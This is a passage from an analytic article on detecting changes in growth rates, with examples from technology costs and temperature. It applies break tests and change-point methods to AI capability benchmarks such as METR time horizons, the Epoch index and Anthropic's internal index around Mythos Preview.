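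A forecaster in 2003 who used only the 17 fast years would have predicted a 28-fold rise in speed by 2011. Speed rose about fivefold. A straight line through 25 years of data, including eight of the slower years, has a slope of about 45% a year and predicts a 20-fold rise. That is still nearly four times too high, but the longer memory did better because growth had fallen back to almost exactly its old rate. Only the data from before the mid-1980s would have produced an accurate forecast, and using them at any time during the boom would have produced forecasts that were far too low.

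So forecasts with a short memory were more accurate for supercomputers, while for processors both did poorly but those with a long memory had smaller errors. No window could have predicted any of these breaks on the day it happened. The window determined how long the forecaster kept using the old rate afterwards, and whether they considered a return to an earlier rate.

### How far does this carry over to AI?

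The backtests generally favor longer memory, but the way researchers chose the technologies probably exaggerates its advantage. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the full series showed no significant improvement, which nobody could have known at the start. Nuclear power, whose costs rose, was one of the 13. People are also less likely to have collected data on technologies whose progress stopped early. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their sample, taken from published experience curves, probably has a strong bias. A similar objection applies to METR's time horizon, which people pay attention to partly because it has kept rising.

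AI also improves faster than any technology in the sample. The fastest of the 53 was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months. METR's long-run trend has a doubling time of under seven months, and Kinniment and colleagues' latest estimate is 3.6 months. Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies improve less steadily, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in log terms. At the 212-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues published, this would give yearly shocks of about 1.3 doublings. A two-year forecast from seven years of data would then typically be off by a factor of more than four. This extrapolates the relationship well beyond Farmer and Lafond's data, but it gives no reason to think that a steep trend is especially dependable.

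A dollar is also a more stable unit than a test score. Even so, Farmer and Lafond had trouble with products such as televisions, which got better as well as cheaper, and they think cleaner units would have improved the forecasts. This problem is worse for benchmarks, because the tasks change along with the models. Some of what looks like a shock to AI progress will be a change in the tasks, and the cost data can't show how much.

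The noise differs between the cost data and METR's series, and this difference has the clearest practical effect. In the cost data, a surprise in one year tends to continue in the next, so the best starting point for a forecast lies slightly beyond the last observation. In METR's series, much of the surprise in any single result is measurement error, which doesn't carry over to the next model's result. That makes θ negative. The extended model is then equivalent to exponential smoothing with a drift and a smoothing constant of 1 + θ for the level. With θ = 0.63, the constant would be 1.63, outside the usual range, and the forecast would overshoot every new data point. If shocks to progress and measurement errors have equal variance, θ is −0.38 and the constant is 0.62, the value that Muth's formula gives. The success of last-point forecasts for costs is therefore a poor reason to start an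 AI forecast from the newest model's score. A starting point between that score and the earlier trend suits noisy measurements better.

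## How is a change in the growth rate detected, and how soon?

The windows, weights and averages described so far limit the damage from a break but don't show whether one has happened. A forecaster who recognised a break early would know which results to discount. Statisticians have several tests for this, all of which trade false alarms against delay. A test that reacts to small surprises will often find breaks that never happened, while a stricter test leaves the forecaster extending the old trend for longer after a real break.

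### One line or two?

Chow's test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, checks for a break at a date chosen in advance. The forecaster fits one straight line to the whole series, then separate lines to the results before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so what matters is whether they fit better by more than noise would explain. If RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the results and a fitted line, the statistic, as *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) sets it out, is

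F = [(RSS_all − RSS_before − RSS_after) / k] / [(RSS_before + RSS_after) / (n − 2k)]

Here n is the number of results, and k = 2 is the number of values that define each line (a level and a slope). The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra value, and the denominator is the remaining noise.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applied this test to a benchmark of how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. Models and human experts each had 40 hours on one graphics processor. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2. On a log scale, a single line through 17 leading models explains 82% of the variation in this multiplier. Separate lines fitted before and after 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, explain 96%. These rounded percentages give an F of about 23, and the exact value was 26.5. With 17 models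 and no break, F at a date chosen in advance would exceed 3.8 only one time in twenty.

That threshold assumes that errors are independent and equally large before and after the date. METR's series meets neither assumption, because the models in it were tested on shared tasks and the strongest models have the widest error bars.

### Searching for the date

Jaffe and Sherburn chose December 2025 by running the test at every model's release date that left at least three models on each side and keeping the date with the largest F. Searching this way gives noise many chances to produce a large F, so the threshold has to be higher than for a date chosen in advance. In 1993, Donald Andrews calculated how much higher. If one coefficient may have changed and the search covers the middle 70% of a long series, the estimated change has to be about three standard errors from zero, instead of the usual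 two or so.

Andrews's thresholds assume plenty of data and explanatory variables without a trend, so they are only a rough guide when the data are a dozen or so models and the explanatory variable is the date. Jaffe and Sherburn simulated their own thresholds instead. They generated 3,000 series with no break by reshuffling the errors around the single line, then repeated the whole search for a break on each series. Fewer than one in a thousand produced an F as large as 26.5.

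Jaffe and Sherburn's other measure, the performance multiplier, compares final scores and ignores how much computing a model used to reach them. Its largest F was 7.2, also in December 2025. At a date chosen in advance, an F that large would turn up by chance only 0.8% of the time, but it turned up in 12% of the simulated searches. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore kept a single line, with a doubling time of 14.6 months. The same runs thus show a sharp acceleration on one measure and no clear one on the other. Part of the reason may be that scores tend to rise slowly late in a run, so a small gain in final score can save many hours of computing.

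The minimum number of models required on each side of the break also matters. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* uses a default of 15% of the data, which would be fewer than two of METR's 11 record-setting models. A line through two points fits perfectly however noisy they are. Requiring three is only slightly safer, and it delays detection. Counting GPT-5.2 itself, the third TasteVal model after the break was GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Its multiplier of 0.21 was lower than GPT-5.2's 0.28, so anyone running the test that month would have had little reason to announce an acceleration.

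Uncertainty about the date also makes the new growth rate less certain. In TasteVal, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it. To get an interval, Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the break again each time. The search picked the same date, 11 December 2025, in only 48% of the resamples, and picked the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%.

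| Break date | 95% interval for the new doubling time | Growth over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 11 December 2025 | 2.3 to 4.8 months | 6-fold to 37-fold |
| Chosen again in each resample | 1.7 to 5.0 months | 5-fold to 130-fold |

Nearly all the extra uncertainty from not knowing the break date is toward faster growth. A later break leaves fewer models to fit after it, and the best fit can be a steep line through just a few of them. A forecaster who finds the best-fitting date and then treats it as known would rule out growth rates that the data allow.

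### Paying for extra breaks

A series may have more than one break. The standard method, by the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, calculates the squared error for every possible segment of the series, then finds the combination of segments with the lowest total. For each number of breaks, the forecaster tests whether adding one more improves the fit by more than would be expected from searching a series that contained only noise beyond the breaks already found. A faster approximation, binary segmentation, splits the series at the single best date and then tries to split each part. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses binary segmentation to find when, during training, a language model begins to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The approximation can miss two breaks that partly cancel out, because neither break alone improves the fit enough.

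AI benchmark series are too short to estimate many breaks in trend. Each break adds a date, a new level and a new slope, so a line with two breaks has eight values to estimate, nearly as many as there are record-setting models in METR's data.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) puts a price on this flexibility:

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + (number of estimated values) × ln(n)

The forecaster chooses the description with the lowest BIC. In an analysis of the Epoch Capabilities Index up to December 2025, Epoch AI compared a straight line with a line that bends once, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The series had 17 record-setting models, so each estimated value added ln(17), or about 2.8 points, to the BIC. The bend required two more values but cut the squared error by about 40%, so the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. If both descriptions were equally plausible beforehand, the bend is now about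 six times as likely as the straight line.

This calculation penalizes the date of the bend as one ordinary parameter, although searching thousands of dates gives the line more freedom than that. A penalty for two more parameters would raise the bent line's BIC to 52.7, above the straight line's. Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the resamples. The evidence for a bend is fairly good, but it depends on how heavily the search is penalized.

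### Watching results as they arrive

All these methods look back over a finished series. To monitor a trend as new models come out, a forecaster can keep a running sum of forecast errors, known as a CUSUM. The statistician E. S. Page proposed the usual version in 1954 for inspecting factory output. With each error measured in standard deviations,

new sum = max(0, old sum + latest error − 0.5)

The subtraction stops ordinary noise from accumulating, and the forecaster declares a break when the sum passes a threshold.

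In the earlier worked case, results arrive every two months with noise of half a doubling, and the doubling time falls from seven months to four. If the forecaster keeps extending the old trend, the first result after the speed-up is 0.43 standard deviations above the forecast on average, the next 0.86, and the next 1.29. If each result lands exactly on the new trend, the sum passes a threshold of 2 at the fourth result, after eight months, and a threshold of 5 at the sixth, after a year. If the trend doesn't change, a threshold of 2 gives a false alarm about once every 39 results and a threshold of 5 about once every 930, so waiting the extra four months removes nearly all the false alarms.

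This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the forecaster knows the old trend exactly. If the old slope is estimated from only a year of results, its typical error is 0.047 doublings per month, almost half the speed-up of 0.107. If the estimated slope is too low, the forecasts will produce the same lengthening run of positive errors as a real acceleration. Forecasts made with Holt's method can also hide a real acceleration. The method adjusts its slope after each forecast error, so the errors shrink as it catches up, and their sum may never reach the threshold.

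Bayesian online change-point detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay introduced in 2007, gives a probability of a break instead of an alarm. It keeps a probability for every possible number of results since the last break. For each possibility, it predicts the next result using only the data since that break. When the result arrives, the possibilities with accurate predictions gain probability and the others lose it. A fixed share of the probability, called the hazard rate, then moves to the possibility that a new break has just occurred. The forecast averages over all the possibilities, so the method also chooses a memory length and revises it with every result.

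How soon a forecaster detects a change depends on how common they think breaks are. Suppose, for simplicity, that the only candidates are the old trend and one particular faster trend, and that two results in a row fall exactly on the faster trend, two standard deviations above the old one. Each result multiplies the odds of the faster trend by about 7.4. A forecaster who started with a 5% chance of a break would raise it to 74%, while one who started with 1% would raise it to 36%. A series as short as METR's has too few breaks to show which starting point is right.

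### How long does a speed-up take to show?

The delay also depends on what kind of break the forecaster allows for. The table uses the same worked case and again treats the old trend as known. It shows the speed-up divided by the standard error of the estimated new slope, first when the level may also have jumped at the break, then when only the slope can have changed.

| Time since the speed-up | Level may have jumped | Only the slope can change |
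|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 12 months | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 16 months | 3.3 | 6.1 |

If a forecaster knows when the speed-up began, allows for a jump in level at that date, and uses a threshold of two standard errors, they have an even chance of detecting the speed-up after about 11 months. If the date is unknown and the threshold is three standard errors, it takes about 15 months. Assuming there was no jump shortens these delays to roughly 7 and 10 months, because the new trend line then has to start where the old one ended. But if the level did jump, the forecaster will mistake part of the jump for faster growth.

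Ho and colleagues found much shorter delays when they tested their own method on synthetic data. They simulated models whose capabilities rose by about 0.55 units a year and then suddenly rose at a multiple of that rate, for example from the start of 2027. Benchmarks got harder at the original rate throughout. Each simulated model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues kept only scores between 5% and 95%. They estimated capabilities from these scores alone, fitted a line with one break to the frontier models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio. (Anthropic calculates a similar slope ratio for its internal index.)

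With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if all the models sped up. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and a fourfold acceleration was detected only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

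A change could not be detected this quickly in METR's series. Ho and colleagues' example has 600 models released over ten years, or about five a month, and noise equal to roughly one month of progress. The worked case has one result every two months, and noise equal to between two and three and a half months of progress.

The method also raised false alarms an average of 38% of the time on synthetic data without any acceleration, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, it would raise 10 correct alarms and 34 false ones over 100 periods, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation, and suggest that established sequential tests might do better. The paper's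 main text and appendix list different settings for the experiments, so the exact rates are less reliable than the general pattern.

### The break of 2024

When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real models, it placed a break in April 2024. Capabilities rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 units a year after it. Their formula for converting capability into METR's time horizon translates this into a fall in doubling time from about 6.4 months to 3.3, close to the fall from seven months to four that Kwa and colleagues had noticed. The new slope was 1.95 times the old one, just below the ratio of 2 that Ho and colleagues required to count a change as a detection. The miss is too narrow to mean much, but the method's false-alarm rate is a good reason not to rely on this result alone.

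Epoch AI has since described much the same data in two ways, first as one trend line that bends and later as separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models.

| Description | Rate before | Rate after | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bent line (data to December 2025) | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | Slope, on 8 April 2024 |
| Separate lines (data to September 2026) | 6 points a year, non-reasoning models | 14 points a year, reasoning models | Level and slope, from September 2024 |

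These fits give similar estimates of current growth but different dates for when it began. The bent line's 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the interval ends. Taken literally, the bent line implies that reasoning models could not have caused the acceleration.

The separate lines suggest a different explanation, a sudden jump in scores. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line in Epoch AI's newer analysis stood at 137.3 points and the other line at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. A bent line can't jump, so to pass through models on both sides, it has to start climbing faster before the jump happens. The reasoning line, if extended backwards, meets the other line in early February 2024, so a bent line fitted to such data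 would tend to bend months too early.

### A jump or a change in slope?

A jump can also look like faster growth. Suppose the index had jumped by 4.7 points in September 2024 but continued to rise at the old rate of 6.4 points a year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced results from the year before and the year after the jump would have a slope of 9.9 points a year. This would look like a 55% acceleration, which would fade as the window moved forward.

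A jump in scores and a change in slope are hard to tell apart at first. After a jump, scores stay 4.7 points above the old trend. After the slope changes from 6.4 to 14.2 points a year, the gap starts at zero and grows by 7.8 points a year, so it also reaches 4.7 points after about seven months. Only later results can separate the two, which is why allowing for both delayed detection in the worked case.

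Later results show that growth sped up after the first reasoning models. If those models had brought only a jump, the frontier would have reached about 148 points by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that month, scored 162.5. Even o3, seven months after the first reasoning models, scored 147.1, when a jump alone implied about 141. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found both a jump and a trend two to three times as fast on most of its measures. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the gain in 2024 was a one-off.

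Epoch AI sorted the models into separate lines after seeing that progress had sped up, and it treated every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. A forecaster in December 2024 had only two record-setting reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, which is too few to estimate a slope and its error. The forecaster would also have had to decide that reasoning models belonged on their own line.

### Explaining METR's bend by its date

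The same problem affects attempts to explain the bend in METR's time horizons. Korenblit refitted METR's data and found a break in early 2024, but described the evidence as favouring a break only weakly, since the bent line received 64% of the statistical weight against a straight one. Epoch AI instead put the break in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. Refitting many times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the record-setting models, gives a median break date of April 2024. Half the dates fall between February and May of that year, but one in twenty is at or before the start of 2023.

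One attempt to explain the faster growth considered three possible causes and found problems with each. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came too early, since OpenAI had used it for InstructGPT in 2022. Reasoning models seemed the best candidate but came too late, because several non-reasoning models were already on the faster trend. A secret technique seemed unlikely, because such an important method would probably have leaked.

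Dates can rule out a possible cause only if the change in growth is dated correctly, and fitting a bent line to a jump that happened in September would date it too early. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models makes reasoning look like a good explanation again. Even then, the dates can't identify the cause, because developers were using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer during the same months. Some people suspect that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, had already benefited from reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which would explain why a non-reasoning model did so well.

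*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) divides capabilities in a similar way but draws the opposite conclusion about the future. It fits levelling-off curves to ordinary and reasoning capabilities separately and finds that growth in the ordinary ones began to slow just after o1-preview came out. By this account, reasoning models hid a slowdown, and progress will soon level off without another advance of the same size. But the paper judges the curves by how closely they fit the data used to estimate them, which favours curves with more parameters. Kinniment and colleagues' November results show no sign of the plateau so far.

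### When there is no date to find

Growth may also have sped up gradually. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proves that with enough data, a break test will reject a constant rate and return a date even if the rate has been rising smoothly throughout. A significant break is therefore evidence that the rate changed, but not that it changed on a particular date. Epoch AI acknowledges that it compared its bent line only with a straight one, not with smoothly accelerating growth. If growth is accelerating smoothly, a line with a constant new slope will soon be too low.

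A more direct test adds a curved term to the line:

y = a + b × t + c × t²

The growth rate is constant if c is zero and rising if c is positive. Vera-Valdés applied this test, along with a gentler curve that uses t × log(t), to monthly global temperatures from 1970 to 2025, after allowing for El Niño and the solar cycle. Both curves showed acceleration in all five major datasets. But once the straight-line part was removed, the two curved terms had a correlation of 0.97, so it was hard to tell from the data which one fit better. A test can therefore show that growth is accelerating without showing which curve to extend, and in this case the two curves give clearly different temperatures for 2050.

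Repeated testing is also a problem in temperature research. One group found no detectable recent surge in data up to 2023. Another group used one more year of data, removed natural variation first, and reported acceleration with over 98% confidence. To find when acceleration first became detectable, Vera-Valdés repeated the test for 432 successive end dates. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so he simulated series without acceleration, ran all 432 tests on each, and set the threshold from the largest result. With the gentler curve and this stricter threshold, acceleration became detectable in mid-2023 in one dataset, late 2023 in another and mid-2024 in a third. It was still not detectable in the other two at the end of 2025.

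Forecasters who recheck the AI trend after every major release are more likely to get a false alarm than those who check once. Jaffe and Sherburn's simulations account for searching over dates in one finished series, but not for repeating the search with each new model. If ten such checks were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 40%. Real checks overlap, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%. To keep it at 5%, the forecaster has to simulate the whole sequence of checks and accept a longer delay before declaring a break.

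## When one model lands far above the line, has the trend changed?

Anthropic began checking its own trend for acceleration in April 2026, and the first model it checked was far above the line. The company keeps an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, built from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a simple measure of changes in pace:

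slope ratio = AECI points per year after the break / AECI points per year before it

Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its frontier series, one on each side of a break, and tried the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The last column of the table comes from a separate calculation, explained below.

| Break placed at | Days until Mythos Preview | Models in late segment | Slope ratio | Ratio that one high score would produce |
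|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 2 | 4.28 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 | 3 | 1.86 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 190 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.7 |

With the break at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.5, it rose from 15.5 to 28.8. Extending the steeper line for a year would have put Anthropic's best model 67 points above Mythos Preview, compared with 29 points above for the other line.

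The shortest segment gives the most extreme figure because its gain is divided by the least time. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out 61 days apart, a sixth of a year, so each extra point on Mythos Preview's score adds six points a year to the slope between them. The same extra point adds 2.6 points a year to the slope of a least-squares line through the 134-day segment, and 1.7 through the 190-day segment.

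One high score is enough to produce all three ratios. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year. If every other model sat exactly on that line and the true rate never changed, the three breaks would still give ratios of 3.6, 2.1 and 1.7. The reported ratios differ somewhat because real models don't sit exactly on a line, but they are close enough to show that all three mostly reflect the same high score and are not three separate pieces of evidence.

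### Checking the measurement

Anthropic tested whether its method would also have shown earlier models as breaks in the trend. In this walk-forward check, it refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then. If every new model had looked like a break when it came out, a high ratio for Mythos Preview would mean very little. This is the right check for such a short series, but Anthropic did not publish the ratio each earlier model would have received, so outsiders can't tell how unusual 1.86 or 4.28 was.

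Anthropic calculated error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that held 95% of the results. The error bars for Mythos Preview were large because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it, so its score depended heavily on the few that were hard enough.

Even these bars are probably too narrow. For a simple average, random 80% subsamples vary only half as much as new sets of benchmarks would. The subsamples also all come from the benchmarks Anthropic's staff chose to track, and Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. Another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. Anthropic found the ratio relatively stable when it left out whole families of benchmarks or groups of models, but it also concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly with the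 data and method.

Anthropic claimed only that its trajectory had bent upwards in the period leading to Mythos Preview, and said it did not know whether later models would continue the new trend.

### A fluke, a jump or faster growth

A result like this has three possible explanations. Mythos Preview may have been a chance outlier, because its benchmarks happened to suit it or one training run went unusually well. The result may also reflect a one-time jump in level, from a discovery or a larger model, or the slope of the trend may have increased.

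In April these readings fitted the newest score equally well, but they predicted different scores for the next models. The table shows how many points above the old line those scores would be under each reading. The faster-growth figures are based on the rate doubling from 13.6 to 27.2 points a year when Mythos Preview came out.

| Reading | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
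| Chance outlier | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |
| One-off jump | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Doubled growth | 5.8 | 9.2 | 12.6 |

The outlier should be the easiest to recognise, because if each score has a standard error of two points, a single comparable model is usually enough to tell a gap of zero from a gap of 5.8. Telling a jump from faster growth takes longer, because the forecaster has to compare two uncertain gaps, Mythos Preview's and the later model's. The difference between them has a standard error of 2.8 points. Under doubled growth the gap widens by 1.1 points a month, so the expected widening reaches twice that standard error after about five months, in early September.

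The outlier is much harder to recognise in a frontier series than this suggests. If Mythos Preview was a fluke and every other model stayed on the old line, no new model would beat it until the line had risen 5.8 points, around 10 September. Until then, the slope ratio would stay as high as it was in April.

### The model that didn't count

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above that line, within the error bars of the old trend, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it.

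Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it did not set a record and was left out of the slope calculation. Mythos Preview remained the last point on the frontier, so the ratio stayed the same, apart from any small shift when Anthropic refitted the index. Counting Opus 4.7 would have lowered the ratio substantially. In the simplified case above, with the break at Opus 4.6, adding a third model 1.0 point above the old line lowers the ratio from 3.6 to 2.2.

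Opus 4.7's gap of 1.0, close to zero and far from 5.8, was evidence against a jump across all of Anthropic's models at once, but it couldn't settle whether the next Mythos would keep the gain. It would have been good evidence for an outlier if all of Anthropic's models formed one series. But Mythos and Opus are different model families, and the commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, treats Mythos as the larger of the two. A jump that came with a larger model would not lift the next Opus.

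It was also too early to tell whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's staff first got access to an early version on 24 February, about seven weeks before Opus 4.7 came out, so any help it gave would mostly have gone into later models.

Those later models didn't fall back to the old line. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Both figures are below all three of April's ratios, which is expected because the late segment covers more time and a single high score has less influence. But both are well above 1, and a fluke in April could no longer explain that.

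### Could a single jump still explain it?

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to the scores of the company's unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

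That interval excludes a ratio of 1, so it is good evidence that something changed, but it is much weaker evidence against a one-time jump with no change in the growth rate. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, the new trend rises 29 points a year, which makes the earlier rate about 15. If growth had stayed at 15 points a year and Mythos Preview had raised the level by 5.8 points in April, halfway through METR's twelve months, a straight line through evenly spaced models from that year would rise about 24 points a year. The ratio would then be about 1.6, which is inside METR's interval and close to the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5.

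So we can't tell from the ratio alone which reading is right, and we need evidence from models released or trained after Mythos Preview. A model from October 2026 should score between seven and eight points above Mythos Preview if the old slope holds, and 14 or 15 points above it if METR's new slope does.

thezvi accepts that the public models alone could support a single step at Mythos with no other change in the rate, though he was always sceptical of that reading. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule it out, and that adding them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Infobae reports that METR gives the same explanation. The added models were three known by codenames. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that training finished in July for Model 2, in August or September for Model 3 and in September or October for Model 4.

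Three models is a small sample, and they may not be fully independent. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models, and inferred that each pair came from the same underlying model at different stages of training. If so, the unreleased versions partly repeat information from the public ones. The result therefore depends heavily on Model 4, the newest point, just as April's ratios depended heavily on Mythos Preview.

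Adding unreleased models mostly at the recent end can also make the line steeper by itself, because a company's internal models tend to be ahead of its public ones. Apart from Models 2 to 4, the only unreleased model that The Indian Express mentions dates from 2022. This bias seems small, though. The unreleased models that share dates with public ones score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. Raising the end of a one-year line by that much adds about 0.1 to the ratio, which could explain half the change from 1.7 to 1.9 but not the acceleration as a whole.

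dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and concluded that it rebuts a jump on its own. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope matched the data quite well, however. That would be the pattern that Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived, a one-off gain and a faster trend together. The combination seems more plausible than either pure reading, because Mythos Preview did land well above the models around it and later models then rose too quickly for the old slope.

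dprkay's description and METR's single faster line give nearly the same forecasts for the next few months. The first implies growth of about 25 points a year from here and the second 29, so after six months they differ by two points. That is only slightly more than the gap between the internal and public versions of what may be the same model.

In April, Anthropic's middle estimate of the late slope, with the break at Opus 4.5, was 28.8 points a year, almost exactly the slope of METR's trend. But the estimate was based on only three models, one of them far above the other two, and a jump with no change in slope would have given nearly the same number. Someone who extended that slope in April would have made a good forecast, but the evidence wasn't enough to support it.

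### What could make 1.9 too high or too low

METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. That range is wider than METR's confidence interval, which starts at 1.5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method can lower the estimate further than sampling error can.

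The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either way, a forecaster shouldn't apply 1.9 to the whole AI frontier.

The overall frontier can also speed up without any single company speeding up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows this with revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualised eightfold in 2026 as Anthropic's share grew. A capability frontier can accelerate in the same way when a company that improves faster takes the lead.

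METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists several ways the team could be overestimating the acceleration. The AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and gains there may not carry over to other work. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and an early rate of 18 points a year instead of 15 would reduce the ratio from 1.9 to 1.6.

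A slow early period affects the ratio much more than it affects a forecast. A forecast that extends the recent trend uses 29 points a year, whatever the earlier rate was. The early rate matters if you expect growth to return to normal, because growth would slow less if the normal rate were higher.

METR also gave reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, so an average over the whole year would lag behind the current pace. Automating more research tasks could speed up progress again. There was also evidence that the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which adds further uncertainty and had already widened Mythos Preview's error bars in April.

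Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them, in a quote in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

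The redactions weaken the report as evidence, but they don't obviously bias it in one direction, and METR could disclose which conclusions depended on hidden material. Its team also began by thinking that a marked acceleration would be surprising, since research tends to have diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. This makes the team's finding of a doubling somewhat more convincing than if they had predicted one. However, NDTV reports internal disagreement, and the doubling is the estimate of most, but not all, of the project's staff.

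### Will the faster rate last?

Whether a speed-up lasts depends partly on its cause. In April Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to specific advances by human researchers, made without significant help from the AI models of the time. It based this on interviews with the people involved and withheld the details. A few discoveries readily explain a jump, but they explain lasting faster growth only if similar ones keep coming.

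Help from AI is more likely to change the slope, because each better model can help more with the next one. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration by October was due to AI, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If that is right, the measured acceleration began partly for reasons that might have faded and continued mostly because of help from AI, which might grow.

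Anthropic's own figures allow a rough check. In April its technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and the company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain speeds it up about 1.3 times. By October, The Indian Express reports, staff using the best internal model put their gain at about twelvefold, which would speed progress up about 1.6 times. METR's 80% share of a 1.9-fold rate comes to about 1.7. The October answers came from informal polls that METR considered very weak evidence, so the agreement shouldn't carry much weight. But it suggests that AI help could account for most of the current acceleration even if models don't yet do research alone.

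METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This removes one reason to expect a return to the old rate, because a company can't keep accelerating its spending on compute. METR also saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but it said it was not confident in that conclusion. Its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks as it got more detailed information.

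## Which trends have best predicted AI results not yet seen?

After a speed-up, a forecaster can extend the old rate, the new rate, a rate in between, or a curve whose rate keeps changing. A backtest helps them choose because it scores each trend on results not used to fit it.

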